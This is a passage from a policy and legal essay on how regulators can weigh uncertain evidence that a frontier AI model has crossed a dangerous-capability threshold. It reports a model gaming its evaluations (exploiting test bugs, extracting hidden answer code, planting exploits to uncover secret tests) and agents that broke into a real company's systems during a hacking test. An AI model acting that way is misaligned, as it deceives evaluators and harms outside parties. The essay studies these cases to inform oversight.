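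The interval also accounts only for chance under AISI's test conditions. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with a higher one. But the simulated network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but is not certain whether it could attack well-defended ones. In the reporting standard's terms, the result rules in the first ability. If the model had repeatedly failed against such an easy target, even with a high token limit, that would have been good evidence that it could not attack well-defended networks.

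Claude Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading too much into this failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network parts of the simulation. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones might be luck, since the two intervals overlap heavily, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Even if the first version did lack the ability, a regulator that had cleared "Claude Mythos Preview" based on the first result would soon have been wrong about a model with the same name.

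A test designed for one purpose can also mislead when used for another. When AISI estimates long-term trends, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. A company could quote such a score accurately and still mislead the attorney general about what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve.

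### How scoring rules change a result

The choice of scoring rule can change a result even more than luck can. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

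METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

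If a law set its threshold at 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be above it under one scoring rule and below it under two. The right rule probably depends on the ability being measured. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for software engineering, because a model that steals the answers has not shown that it can write the program. But GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover a secret set of tests, which is itself minor hacking. A regulator concerned with network attacks would want to know how the model cheated, and might worry more about the runs scored as failures than about the successes.

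METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a sensible inference from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from benchmark scores, but OpenAI supplied the scores. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator could reasonably give METR's opinion more weight than OpenAI's, but less than that of an evaluator with its own data and freedom to publish.

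### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Developers also have to act on uncertain test results, and some take precautions before they know whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

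OpenAI had expert opinions and a few days of internal test results. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development, as its framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that Astra did meet it, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

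OpenAI had much better evidence by then. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. On that version, Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-protected operating system.

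These last tests come close to showing that the model has the capability, because they closely resemble the ability described in OpenAI's definition. Some judgement was still necessary, because OpenAI's account of its finding relies on the first way of meeting the definition, which requires success against "many" systems, and the published examples from the expert tests concern one browser and one operating system. The second way, carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish, does not require success against many systems.

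A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability does not by itself give a regulator reasonable grounds even to suspect that the model has it. Reasonable suspicion requires objective facts that point towards the capability. A company cannot rule out a capability whenever its evidence of absence is incomplete, either because it has seen worrying results or because it has hardly looked. Taken literally, the phrase applies to any capable model that nobody has tested. The regulator therefore has to look at the company's reasons for the statement.

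The reasons OpenAI gave on 7 August concerned this particular model. By analogy with the police cases, the strong results in specific tests and the experts' assessments would have supported reasonable suspicion, but they might not have supported belief, because OpenAI called the evaluations preliminary and published no scores. The evidence of 1 September would have comfortably supported belief.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports two different kinds of finding about Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The CB-2 threshold concerns models that can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

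Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold, but that Claude Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as crossing it. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It also scored more than twice the experts' average on a test of practical virology knowledge. But on a test of designing DNA that could get past the checks of companies that make it to order, it met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. Anthropic concludes that the model "may" cross the threshold.

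Anthropic decided that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold. Experts who worked with it found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. None rated it equal to a world-leading expert, but they disagreed sharply. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. In another exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against a crop disease, and the graders could not reliably distinguish the specialists' plans from the generalists'. This suggests that the model can make up for much of a team's lack of specialist knowledge, which is some evidence that it does cross the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the judgement of a few people.

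Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to the model's advanced biology capabilities, as it had done with the previous model. A regulator who treated this restriction as an admission that the model had reached CB-2 would contradict Anthropic's stated conclusion. A precautionary safeguard shows that a company thought a risk was worth guarding against, and a company may guard against even a fairly unlikely harm if it would be terrible. If regulators treated every safeguard as an admission, companies would also have a reason to delay safeguards or stop explaining them.

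A regulator can, however, use the reasons a company gives as evidence, like any other facts. A direct statement that a model has reached a threshold is also an admission in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI made one about Astra on 1 September. Companies do not always distinguish between saying that a model has reached a threshold and treating it as if it had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" its models as High, the level below Critical, in cybersecurity and biology, but states flatly that none of them reach High in self-improvement. The summary of Anthropic's system card says "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" and adds that the company holds this judgement with some uncertainty, but the detailed results later in the card support only the claim that the model may cross the threshold. It would be fair for a regulator to quote the summary and for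 Anthropic to cite the longer passage in reply.

Developers often carry precautions over from one model to the next. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with such weapons, and it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). More recently, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". This is a reasonable approach for a company, but a regulator may learn more from the label about the previous model's safeguards than about any test of the new one.

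Even when a company clearly admits that its model has crossed a threshold, it is referring to its own threshold, which may differ from the one in the statute. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The regulator has to compare the company's facts with the legal definition, whatever the company calls the level.

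### Evidence without the developer's help

If the company says nothing useful, the attorney general can still estimate how much computing the model used in training by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieved in practice and the length of training. Because the estimate is a product, the uncertainty in each factor multiplies too. Suppose the attorney general believes the company used 20,000 to 40,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but achieved 30 to 50 percent of that speed. The lowest values give about 3 × 10^25 operations and the highest about 2 × 10^26.

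This range is wide, but all of it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the estimate would be good evidence that the EU's presumption applies. It straddles California's threshold of 10^26, so it could not establish that SB 53 covers the model. The range's accuracy also depends on the guesses used to produce it. An outsider who did not know about a second data centre would produce a wrong estimate that looked just as precise.

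Even an exact count of training operations would be little help in judging whether a model can attack networks, though Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, considers training compute useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. In his example, a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts and reasons for longer. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

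Public benchmarks relate more directly to ability. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of research on testing language models, describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models' scores were so close that the differences between them meant little. They also cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Models may also have seen the answers in training, which is why OpenAI rebuilt its hacking benchmark. A high public score on realistic attack tasks is a good reason to ask the company questions, but a two-point lead over a rival is hardly evidence of greater ability.

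The attorney general could also hire experts to test the model through its public interface. A success would be strong evidence, because it would show that the model has the ability and that the safeguards failed to block it. A failure might show only that the safeguards work. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can use, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic expects Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to block some harmless requests too. Similarly, the hacking results that OpenAI published for Astra come from a version with special access, and an outsider with an ordinary account would get weaker results. In the tester's case, this evidence doesn't exist yet because the company hasn't released the model.

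Incidents show what models do outside a simulation. While taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, some of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the real, defended systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it is not always clear which model caused an incident. An outsider who knew about the attack and that OpenAI was developing Astra, an unusually capable model, might easily have blamed it. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, but outsiders would need the company's logs to check. A lack of incidents proves little about a model's capability, since a company may be guarding a dangerous model well.

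Unlike the other outside sources, a whistleblower can describe an unreleased model and how the company tested it. The tester in the earlier example can tell the attorney general which version made the attack, what tools it had, how many attempts failed and which logs to ask for. But one employee may not know everything. That tester did not know about the password, and someone who saw only the final score would know even less.

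These sources support each other only if they are independent, like the police informants in O'Hara's case. One mistake by a developer could affect its system card, a news report about the card and an outside evaluation that relies on the developer's scores, so they are not three independent sources. The table applies the standards of suspicion and belief from the police cases to each source.

| Source | What it can support alone | What it can support in combination |
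|---|---|---|
| Outside estimate of training compute | That a compute threshold applies, if the whole range lies above it; almost nothing about a particular ability | Makes a tip or leaked score more plausible |
| Public benchmark score | Questions to the developer; suspicion if the tasks closely resemble the ability | Belief, with evidence that the test is reliable and the answers had not leaked |
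| Success through the public interface | Suspicion, if the tester supplies a full record | Belief, once an independent tester repeats it |
| Failure through the public interface | Very little, because safeguards may explain it | Evidence of absence, if tests without safeguards also fail |
| Real-world incident | That some system has the ability | Belief about a particular model, once logs or a witness identify it |
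| Whistleblower | Suspicion if the account is specific; belief if a named witness saw the test and answers questions convincingly | A strong case for belief, with matching logs or a repeated test |
| Developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" the ability | Nothing without reasons; suspicion if the reasons are specific to the model | Belief, with detailed test results |
| Developer's statement that the model meets its own threshold | Belief that the model meets that threshold | Belief that it meets the legal threshold, if the facts fit the legal definition |
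| Independent test with full access | After a documented success, belief; after failures, an upper limit on the success rate in those conditions | Strong evidence of absence, if the test is easier than the dangerous task and other well-resourced tests agree |

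## How probable a crossing must be before a regulator acts

Courts attach no percentages to suspicion or belief, but legislators still have to decide which of them is enough for which power. One way to decide is to compare the costs of two mistakes: restricting a model that is below the capability threshold, and leaving alone a model that is above it. The comparison uses three quantities:

- p is the probability, given the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold.
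- F is the cost of acting wrongly, meaning everything that the developer, its customers and other people lose if the regulator restricts a model that is below the threshold.
- M is the avoidable loss from wrongly failing to act. It is the harm that the restriction would have prevented if the model is above the threshold, minus the benefits that the restriction would have sacrificed.

If the regulator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected loss is pM. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

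p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real crossing would be as harmful as a false alarm, the regulator needs a probability above 50 percent to act, which is the ordinary civil standard. If missing a real crossing would be nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

The rule assumes that the regulator has one measure available and must use it now or not at all. F and M must be in the same unit and must not depend on how strong the evidence is. It treats a dollar of loss the same whether it comes from a cancelled subscription or a catastrophe. The rule also ignores how the prospect of a restriction affects what companies build.

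*American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986), a US federal appeals court judgment, used the same rule for preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until a trial. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its distributor, and the court had to decide whether the manufacturer must keep the distributor until the trial. Judge Posner multiplied the harm from each possible mistake by the probability of making it, and chose the course with the smaller product. A regulator is in a similar position, because both have to act on what Posner called an "incomplete record".

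### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A regulator is considering whether to restrict the model in the tester's letter. If the model has crossed the threshold, either a temporary suspension or a permanent ban would avoid a net loss of $16 billion, so M is $16 billion for both. A mistaken suspension would cost $4 billion and a mistaken ban $24 billion. The suspension is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a crossing is above 4/(4 + 16), or 20 percent, and the ban if it is above 24/(24 + 16), or 60 percent.

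Before seeing any test results, the regulator puts the chance of a crossing at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model has crossed the threshold than if it has not. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The first test result has a ratio of three, and a second, independent result has a ratio of four.

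| Evidence | Odds | Probability | Enough for suspension (20%)? | Enough for a ban (60%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 to 9 | 10% | No | No |
| First result, ratio of three | 3 to 9 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Second result, ratio of four | 12 to 9 | 57% | Yes | No |
| News report of the second result, if the regulator treats it as new | 48 to 9 | 84% | Yes | Apparently |

The evidence supports a suspension after the first result, but even both results together do not quite support a ban.

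The last row shows how a regulator could ban the model by counting the same test result twice. A newspaper reports the second result, and the regulator treats the article as a third piece of evidence with a ratio of four. The probability rises to 84 percent even though nobody has run another test. Once the regulator knows the result, the article is equally likely whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, so its ratio is one and the probability should stay at 57 percent.

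Shared sources are often harder to spot than this. If a company uses one AI model to review another's work, the two may make the same mistakes if both come from the same base model. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) suggests that a company claiming independent review could be required to show that the reviewing model belongs to a different family, which a third party could check by fingerprinting the models.

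Test results can overlap as well. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. Fixed prompts may have a milder version of the problem. If a benchmark consists of groups of 25 similar prompts whose results have a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, a thousand prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

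The starting figure can matter as much as the tests. With the same two results, a regulator that started at 2 percent would end just below the 20 percent it needs for a suspension, while one that started at 30 percent would end at 84 percent and could impose a ban. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, acknowledges that using such starting figures in law is controversial, but argues that ignoring them when regulating future conduct would be like a doctor reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

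This is a good argument for using base rates, but it is hard to reconcile with the police cases. If one in four models of a certain kind crossed the threshold, the formula would allow the regulator to suspend all of them without testing any, which the rule against generalised suspicion would forbid.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the regulator still puts the probability of a crossing at 10 percent and can order one test. The test comes back positive for 90 percent of models over the line and 30 percent of the others. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the model is over the line, the same ratio as for the first result in the table.

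Without the test, the regulator leaves the model alone, because 10 percent is too low for a suspension. The expected loss is 10 percent of $16 billion, or $1.6 billion. With the test, the regulator suspends the model after a positive result and leaves it alone after a negative one, which would lower the probability to below 2 percent. It can still make either mistake:

- It misses a dangerous model with probability 0.1 × 0.1, at a cost of $16 billion. This contributes $0.16 billion to the expected loss.
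- It suspends a model that is under the line with probability 0.9 × 0.3, at a cost of $4 billion. This contributes $1.08 billion.

The total is $1.24 billion, so the test reduces the expected loss by $360 million. It is worth ordering if it costs no more than that, including the burden on the company and the regulator's expenses. If $1.6 billion of the $16 billion loss would occur while the test was running, the delay would reduce the test's value to $216 million.

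A test is useful only if its result could change the decision. In this example, a positive result raises the probability to at least the 20 percent needed for a suspension if the starting probability is at least about 8 percent. If the test gave false alarms for only 5 percent of models below the capability threshold, a starting probability of about 1.4 percent would be enough. If the starting probability is above about 64 percent, the original test is of no use for the suspension decision, because the regulator would suspend the model even after a negative result.

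A test's false-alarm rate matters as much as its detection rate. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that has a 90 percent chance of eliciting harmful behaviour whether the model is dangerous or acceptable. Its result is no evidence of which kind of model was tested. A regulator that relies on a company's test should therefore ask how often the test gives a positive result for models known to lack the capability being tested.

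These figures are the main argument for a low standard for demanding information. Handing over existing logs would presumably cost a company far less than $360 million, and the logs might settle the question. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow 2013) observes that government agencies investigate and screen cases before starting formal proceedings, but that neither judges nor commentators have developed a coherent standard for ending a case early. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* treats the choice between continuing and stopping as related to the problem above, because continuing produces information but burdens both the government and the defendant.

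Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI policy in general in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study those risks. This does not justify unlimited demands for information, because a regulator that asked every developer for everything each week would soon use up the expected savings, and staff might stop writing candid notes about their tests.

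### Why a ban may need more evidence

The ban in the example needs three times the probability that the suspension does. The general argument for standards that rise with the severity of a measure goes as follows:

1. A regulator deciding whether to allow future conduct should choose the option with the lower expected loss.
2. It should therefore act only if the probability of a crossing exceeds F/(F + M).
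3. A more severe measure costs more if it turns out to be a mistake, so F rises with severity.
4. M does not rise in the same proportion.
5. The required probability therefore rises with severity.

Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* supports the first two steps. It considers decisions such as licensing, zoning and merger approval, in which a tribunal permits or prohibits future conduct. If the tribunal lowers its standard of evidence slightly, it prohibits a few more harmful acts and a few more harmless ones. The best standard is the one at which the harm prevented by prohibiting those extra harmful acts equals the benefit lost by prohibiting the extra harmless ones. At that standard, the odds that a borderline act is harmful are F to M, which is equivalent to a probability of F/(F + M).

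Kaplow concludes that the required probability can be very high or very low, depending on what is at stake. Doctors reserve dangerous cancer treatments for patients who almost certainly need them, but they might recommend a cheap, harmless vitamin to someone with only a small chance of benefiting. Criminal courts apply a similar idea when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt. According to *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, the law generally departs from the balance of probabilities because wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act are not equally bad.

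The argument does not cover fines for past conduct. A fine works mainly by changing what companies do beforehand. It deters harmful acts, but it also discourages some harmless ones because companies fear being penalised by mistake. Kaplow therefore analyses punishment separately and finds that the best standard for it has little to do with the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Some restrictions both punish past conduct and prevent future harm, and these require combining the two analyses. For example, taking away a drunk driver's licence punishes the driver and keeps the driver off the road.

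Step 4 is the weakest. Kaplow points out that high stakes alone do not justify a high standard, because multiplying the loss prevented and the cost of a mistake by the same number leaves the required probability unchanged. If the ban cost six times as much as the suspension when mistaken and also prevented six times as much net loss, M would be $96 billion and the ban would need a probability of only 20 percent. A mild measure can also need strong evidence if it achieves very little. A compulsory warning notice that costs $10 million if mistaken and avoids a net loss of $5 million needs a probability of 67 percent, more than the ban.

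Still, step 4 is plausible when most of a restriction's benefit comes early. During a suspension, the company can strengthen its safeguards and the regulator can finish its tests, while a ban continues to impose burdens long after that. The step fails if nothing can make the model safe, because a suspension then only postpones the harm.

Kaplow's model also has only two options, permission and prohibition, whereas a regulator may be able to choose between a suspension and a ban. The 60 percent figure compares the ban with doing nothing. If the suspension avoids the same net loss as the ban, it is the better choice even at 90 percent, because imposing it by mistake would cost less. The ban is better only if it avoids a greater loss. If it avoided an extra $20 billion, which equals the extra cost of imposing it by mistake, it would be better than the suspension whenever the probability of a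 crossing was above 50 percent.

Legislators should use severity as a guide and also ask what each measure would achieve. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors justify the evidence they require by considering how serious an error would be, whether it would be reversible and what alternatives are feasible.

### Objections to weighing the mistakes

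The $16 billion figure for M was invented for the example, but a real regulator would have to estimate M. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They put the extra harm from public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year. If AI also helped defenders enough to cancel three quarters of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the figure would be $30.7 billion.

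Many of the inputs are the researchers' own provisional judgements, and the result of $67.9 billion depends on an outside estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year. That estimate ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the result could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion.

Critics raised the same problem with Posner's formula. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and opposes any further attempt to quantify civil procedure. But Posner himself wrote that judges usually cannot quantify the factors, and that he meant the formula to show how the factors relate. In the stapler case, he judged the distributor's threatened loss to be substantial without putting a figure on it.

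A regulator can often do the same, because it only needs to know whether M exceeds a break-even value. Rearranging the rule gives M > F(1 − p)/p. For the $4 billion suspension, M must exceed $36 billion if the probability of a crossing is 10 percent, $12 billion if it is 25 percent, and $3 billion if it is 57 percent. Better evidence about the model therefore makes the estimate of M less important.

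Suppose a year's suspension would prevent the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate, but forgo $4 billion of benefits. M would then be between about $10 billion and $132 billion. If a crossing is 57 percent likely, the suspension is worthwhile across that whole range, but at 25 percent it is not worthwhile at the low end. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends this kind of check, in which the assessor asks whether the same action is justified under each possibility that remains credible.

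M also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues find that, of the forms of access they consider, only internal use clearly keeps the expected harm within the range they regard as acceptable. In the tester's case, M would probably be much smaller for an order to stop staff using the model than for an order to delay its release.

Anterola and colleagues also propose a trigger that does not depend on their dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of attempts and the token budget would be fixed in advance. With the exact confidence interval they use, a single success would be enough. Somebody would still have to judge that such a result justifies the cost of stronger safeguards, but only once, when setting the trigger.

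Another worry is that a very large M could justify almost any action. Kaur considers a regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under the rule, this regulator should act if the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1 in 101. Suppose the regulator starts from even odds, and an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100, twice as often as an acceptable one. The company would need 915 harmless answers in a row to bring the probability below that threshold. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need 92,097.

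M may be much smaller once the regulator counts only the loss that its order would prevent. Suppose a hypothetical catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody would use it to cause this catastrophe during the period the suspension would cover, and half the time the attacker could use another model instead. The suspension then prevents an expected $5 billion of harm. Subtracting the $4 billion of lost benefits leaves M at $1 billion, so the probability of a crossing must be at least 80 percent to justify the suspension. A regulator that used the full $10 trillion as M would have acted at 0.04 percent.

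If M is still enormous after these deductions, the regulator should be willing to act on slight evidence, at least by imposing a short restriction that it can easily lift. Kaplow likewise thinks that an examiner should be surer of a driver's safety before licensing the driver to carry hazardous substances. But officials who want to hurt a particular company could assert a huge M. Kaplow accepts that a high standard of evidence may be especially valuable where a government might use the legal system against its opponents. A statute can provide some protection by requiring objective facts about the particular model before any restriction, however large the feared loss.

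Companies may reply that they cannot plan around a formula if officials can change its inputs from case to case. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a 1992 article that found that clear rules reduce the cost of compliance, while vague standards deter useful activity. Kaplow notes a similar effect in drug research, where the possibility that a regulator will refuse approval affects how much companies invest.

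Legislators can avoid most of this uncertainty by weighing the considerations once and writing the result into the statute. For example, they might set a separate standard for each power and require more than reasonable belief for a ban. The regulator could also publish, before testing starts, which results would normally lead to which measure. Fixed standards would be too strict or too lenient for some models, but companies would know in advance which standards applied.

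Another reason to leave the weighing to legislators is that people disagree about which error is worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some stakeholders would rather tolerate unnecessary audits, while others would rather tolerate dangerous companies escaping scrutiny. Judges may also refuse to do this weighing. Brooks (2023) describes how the US Supreme Court blocked a Covid-19 mandate from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. After finding that the agency had exceeded its powers, the court declined to weigh billions of dollars in compliance costs against a claimed 6,500 lives, saying this was a job for elected officials.

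Finally, a regulator might use a series of temporary orders to impose what amounts to a ban. Six suspensions at $4 billion each cost as much as the $24 billion ban in the example, yet each appears to need only a 20 percent probability of a crossing. If the six orders together avoid only one $16 billion loss, using 20 percent for each order counts that loss six times. Each order then avoids about $2.7 billion on average, and the required probability is 4/(4 + 2.7), or 60 percent, the same as for the ban. If each order avoids a separate $16 billion loss, a ban covering the whole period would also need only 20 percent. The regulator therefore has to work out at every renewal how much further loss the extension would prevent. A time limit on each order gives little protection if officials can renew it without doing this.

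F may also grow from one order to the next, as customers leave and investors lose patience. The stapler manufacturer filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. Posner doubted that the injunction was to blame, partly because the company had never asked the trial judge to lift it, but he agreed that a court should count the costs of a bankruptcy that its order might cause.

The regulator should also have learned something during the first suspension. Suppose it put the probability of a crossing at 57 percent when it suspended the model, and a new, independent test with the same error rates as the earlier one comes back negative. The probability falls to 16 percent, which is below the 20 percent needed for a suspension, so the regulator should allow the model back into use.

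## When a developer withholds information or gives only part of it

A test helps a regulator only if the regulator sees the result. Suppose a law let California's attorney general demand the records of the network attack described in the tester's letter, and the company replied that it had nothing to share. Only some of the possible reasons for that reply would be cause for concern about the model.

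### Four reasons for a missing answer

The company might have the logs and refuse to hand them over. It might send the logs of ten failed attempts and leave out the successes. If the tester is mistaken, the company might never have run the test. Or it might be unable to know the answer, because nobody has built a test that could settle the question.

| What the developer does | What a regulator may infer about the model | Sensible next step |
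|---|---|---|
| Refuses to hand over results | They are probably worse than the company would like, unless it has another good reason to refuse | Offer confidential access, then count a continued refusal against the company |
| Answers selectively | The missing results are probably worse than the ones it sent | Ask for a complete list of tests and attempts |
| Never ran the test | Very little, unless the company avoided the test because it expected a bad result | Order the test |
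| Cannot know the answer | Nothing | Decide on the other evidence |

A selective answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, and the company tests it in batches of ten. Each batch has a 35 percent chance of containing only failures. If the company runs five batches and reports only the one with the fewest successes, there is an 88 percent chance that it can truthfully report ten failures out of ten. The earlier upper limit of 31 percent for ten straight failures is valid only if the company did not pick the batch after seeing the results.

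If the company never ran the test, what the regulator can infer depends on the reason. A company that skipped an expensive test because the ability seemed remote has given the regulator almost no evidence either way. If managers cancelled a planned test after a worrying pilot, the pilot is itself evidence, and the cancellation suggests what they expected to find. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about incentives not to look applies here, and the regulator can address it better by ordering the test than by guessing the result.

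Pressing a company harder is useless if nobody can know the answer. Even AISI could not say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. A regulator that punished companies for admitting such uncertainty would soon receive confident but unsupported answers.

All four situations can look the same from outside, and a company that is refusing to share results has a motive to claim that it never ran the test. The regulator should therefore ask whether any results exist before asking what they are. The company knows the answer, can give it without revealing secrets, and can be caught later if it lies.

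### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 articles that others can infer almost everything from a party's silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) calls this the "unraveling" argument. Applied to AI developers, the argument assumes that everyone knows the developers have results, that disclosure costs nothing, and that the regulator can verify any results it receives, so developers can withhold results but cannot lie about them.

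Suppose four developers have models with danger scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The regulator knows the four scores but not which developer has which, and every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.

1. If all four stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 0.5, for each. The developer with 0.2 can do better by publishing its score.
2. The other three now average 0.6, so the developer with 0.4 publishes too.
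3. The last two average 0.7, so the developer with 0.6 publishes.
4. Only one developer is still silent, and the regulator can work out that its score is 0.8.

The argument extends beyond four developers. Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, applies similar reasoning to sellers who choose which verifiable facts to tell buyers. If the assumptions held for AI, a regulator would hardly need the power to compel answers, because it could assume the worst about any developer that stayed silent.

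In practice, many firms withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. If a manager withholds bad news, outsiders therefore cannot tell him from one who has no information.

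For a numerical version, let danger be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let half of all developers have no results. Developers with results below some cut-off t publish them, and those above t stay silent. The silent group then consists of the uninformed half, whose average danger is 0.5, and a further share of (1 − t)/2, whose average is (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so its danger must equal the average of the silent group:

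[½ × ½ + (1 − t)/2 × (1 + t)/2] / [½ + (1 − t)/2] = t

This simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, which gives t = 2 − √2, about 0.59. Developers with results above 0.59 stay silent, and the average danger of a silent developer's model is also 0.59. A regulator that assumed the worst would be wrong about most silent developers, since 71 percent of them have no results.

If the share of developers without results is q, the same steps give t = 1/(1 + √q). The table below also assumes that a model crosses the legal threshold if its danger is above 0.9. One model in ten does, the same starting figure as in the earlier invented example.

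| Developers with no results | Cut-off, and average danger of the silent group | Silent developers that are hiding results | Chance that a silent developer's model is over the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.51 | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 29% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 68% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.91 | 90% | 91% |

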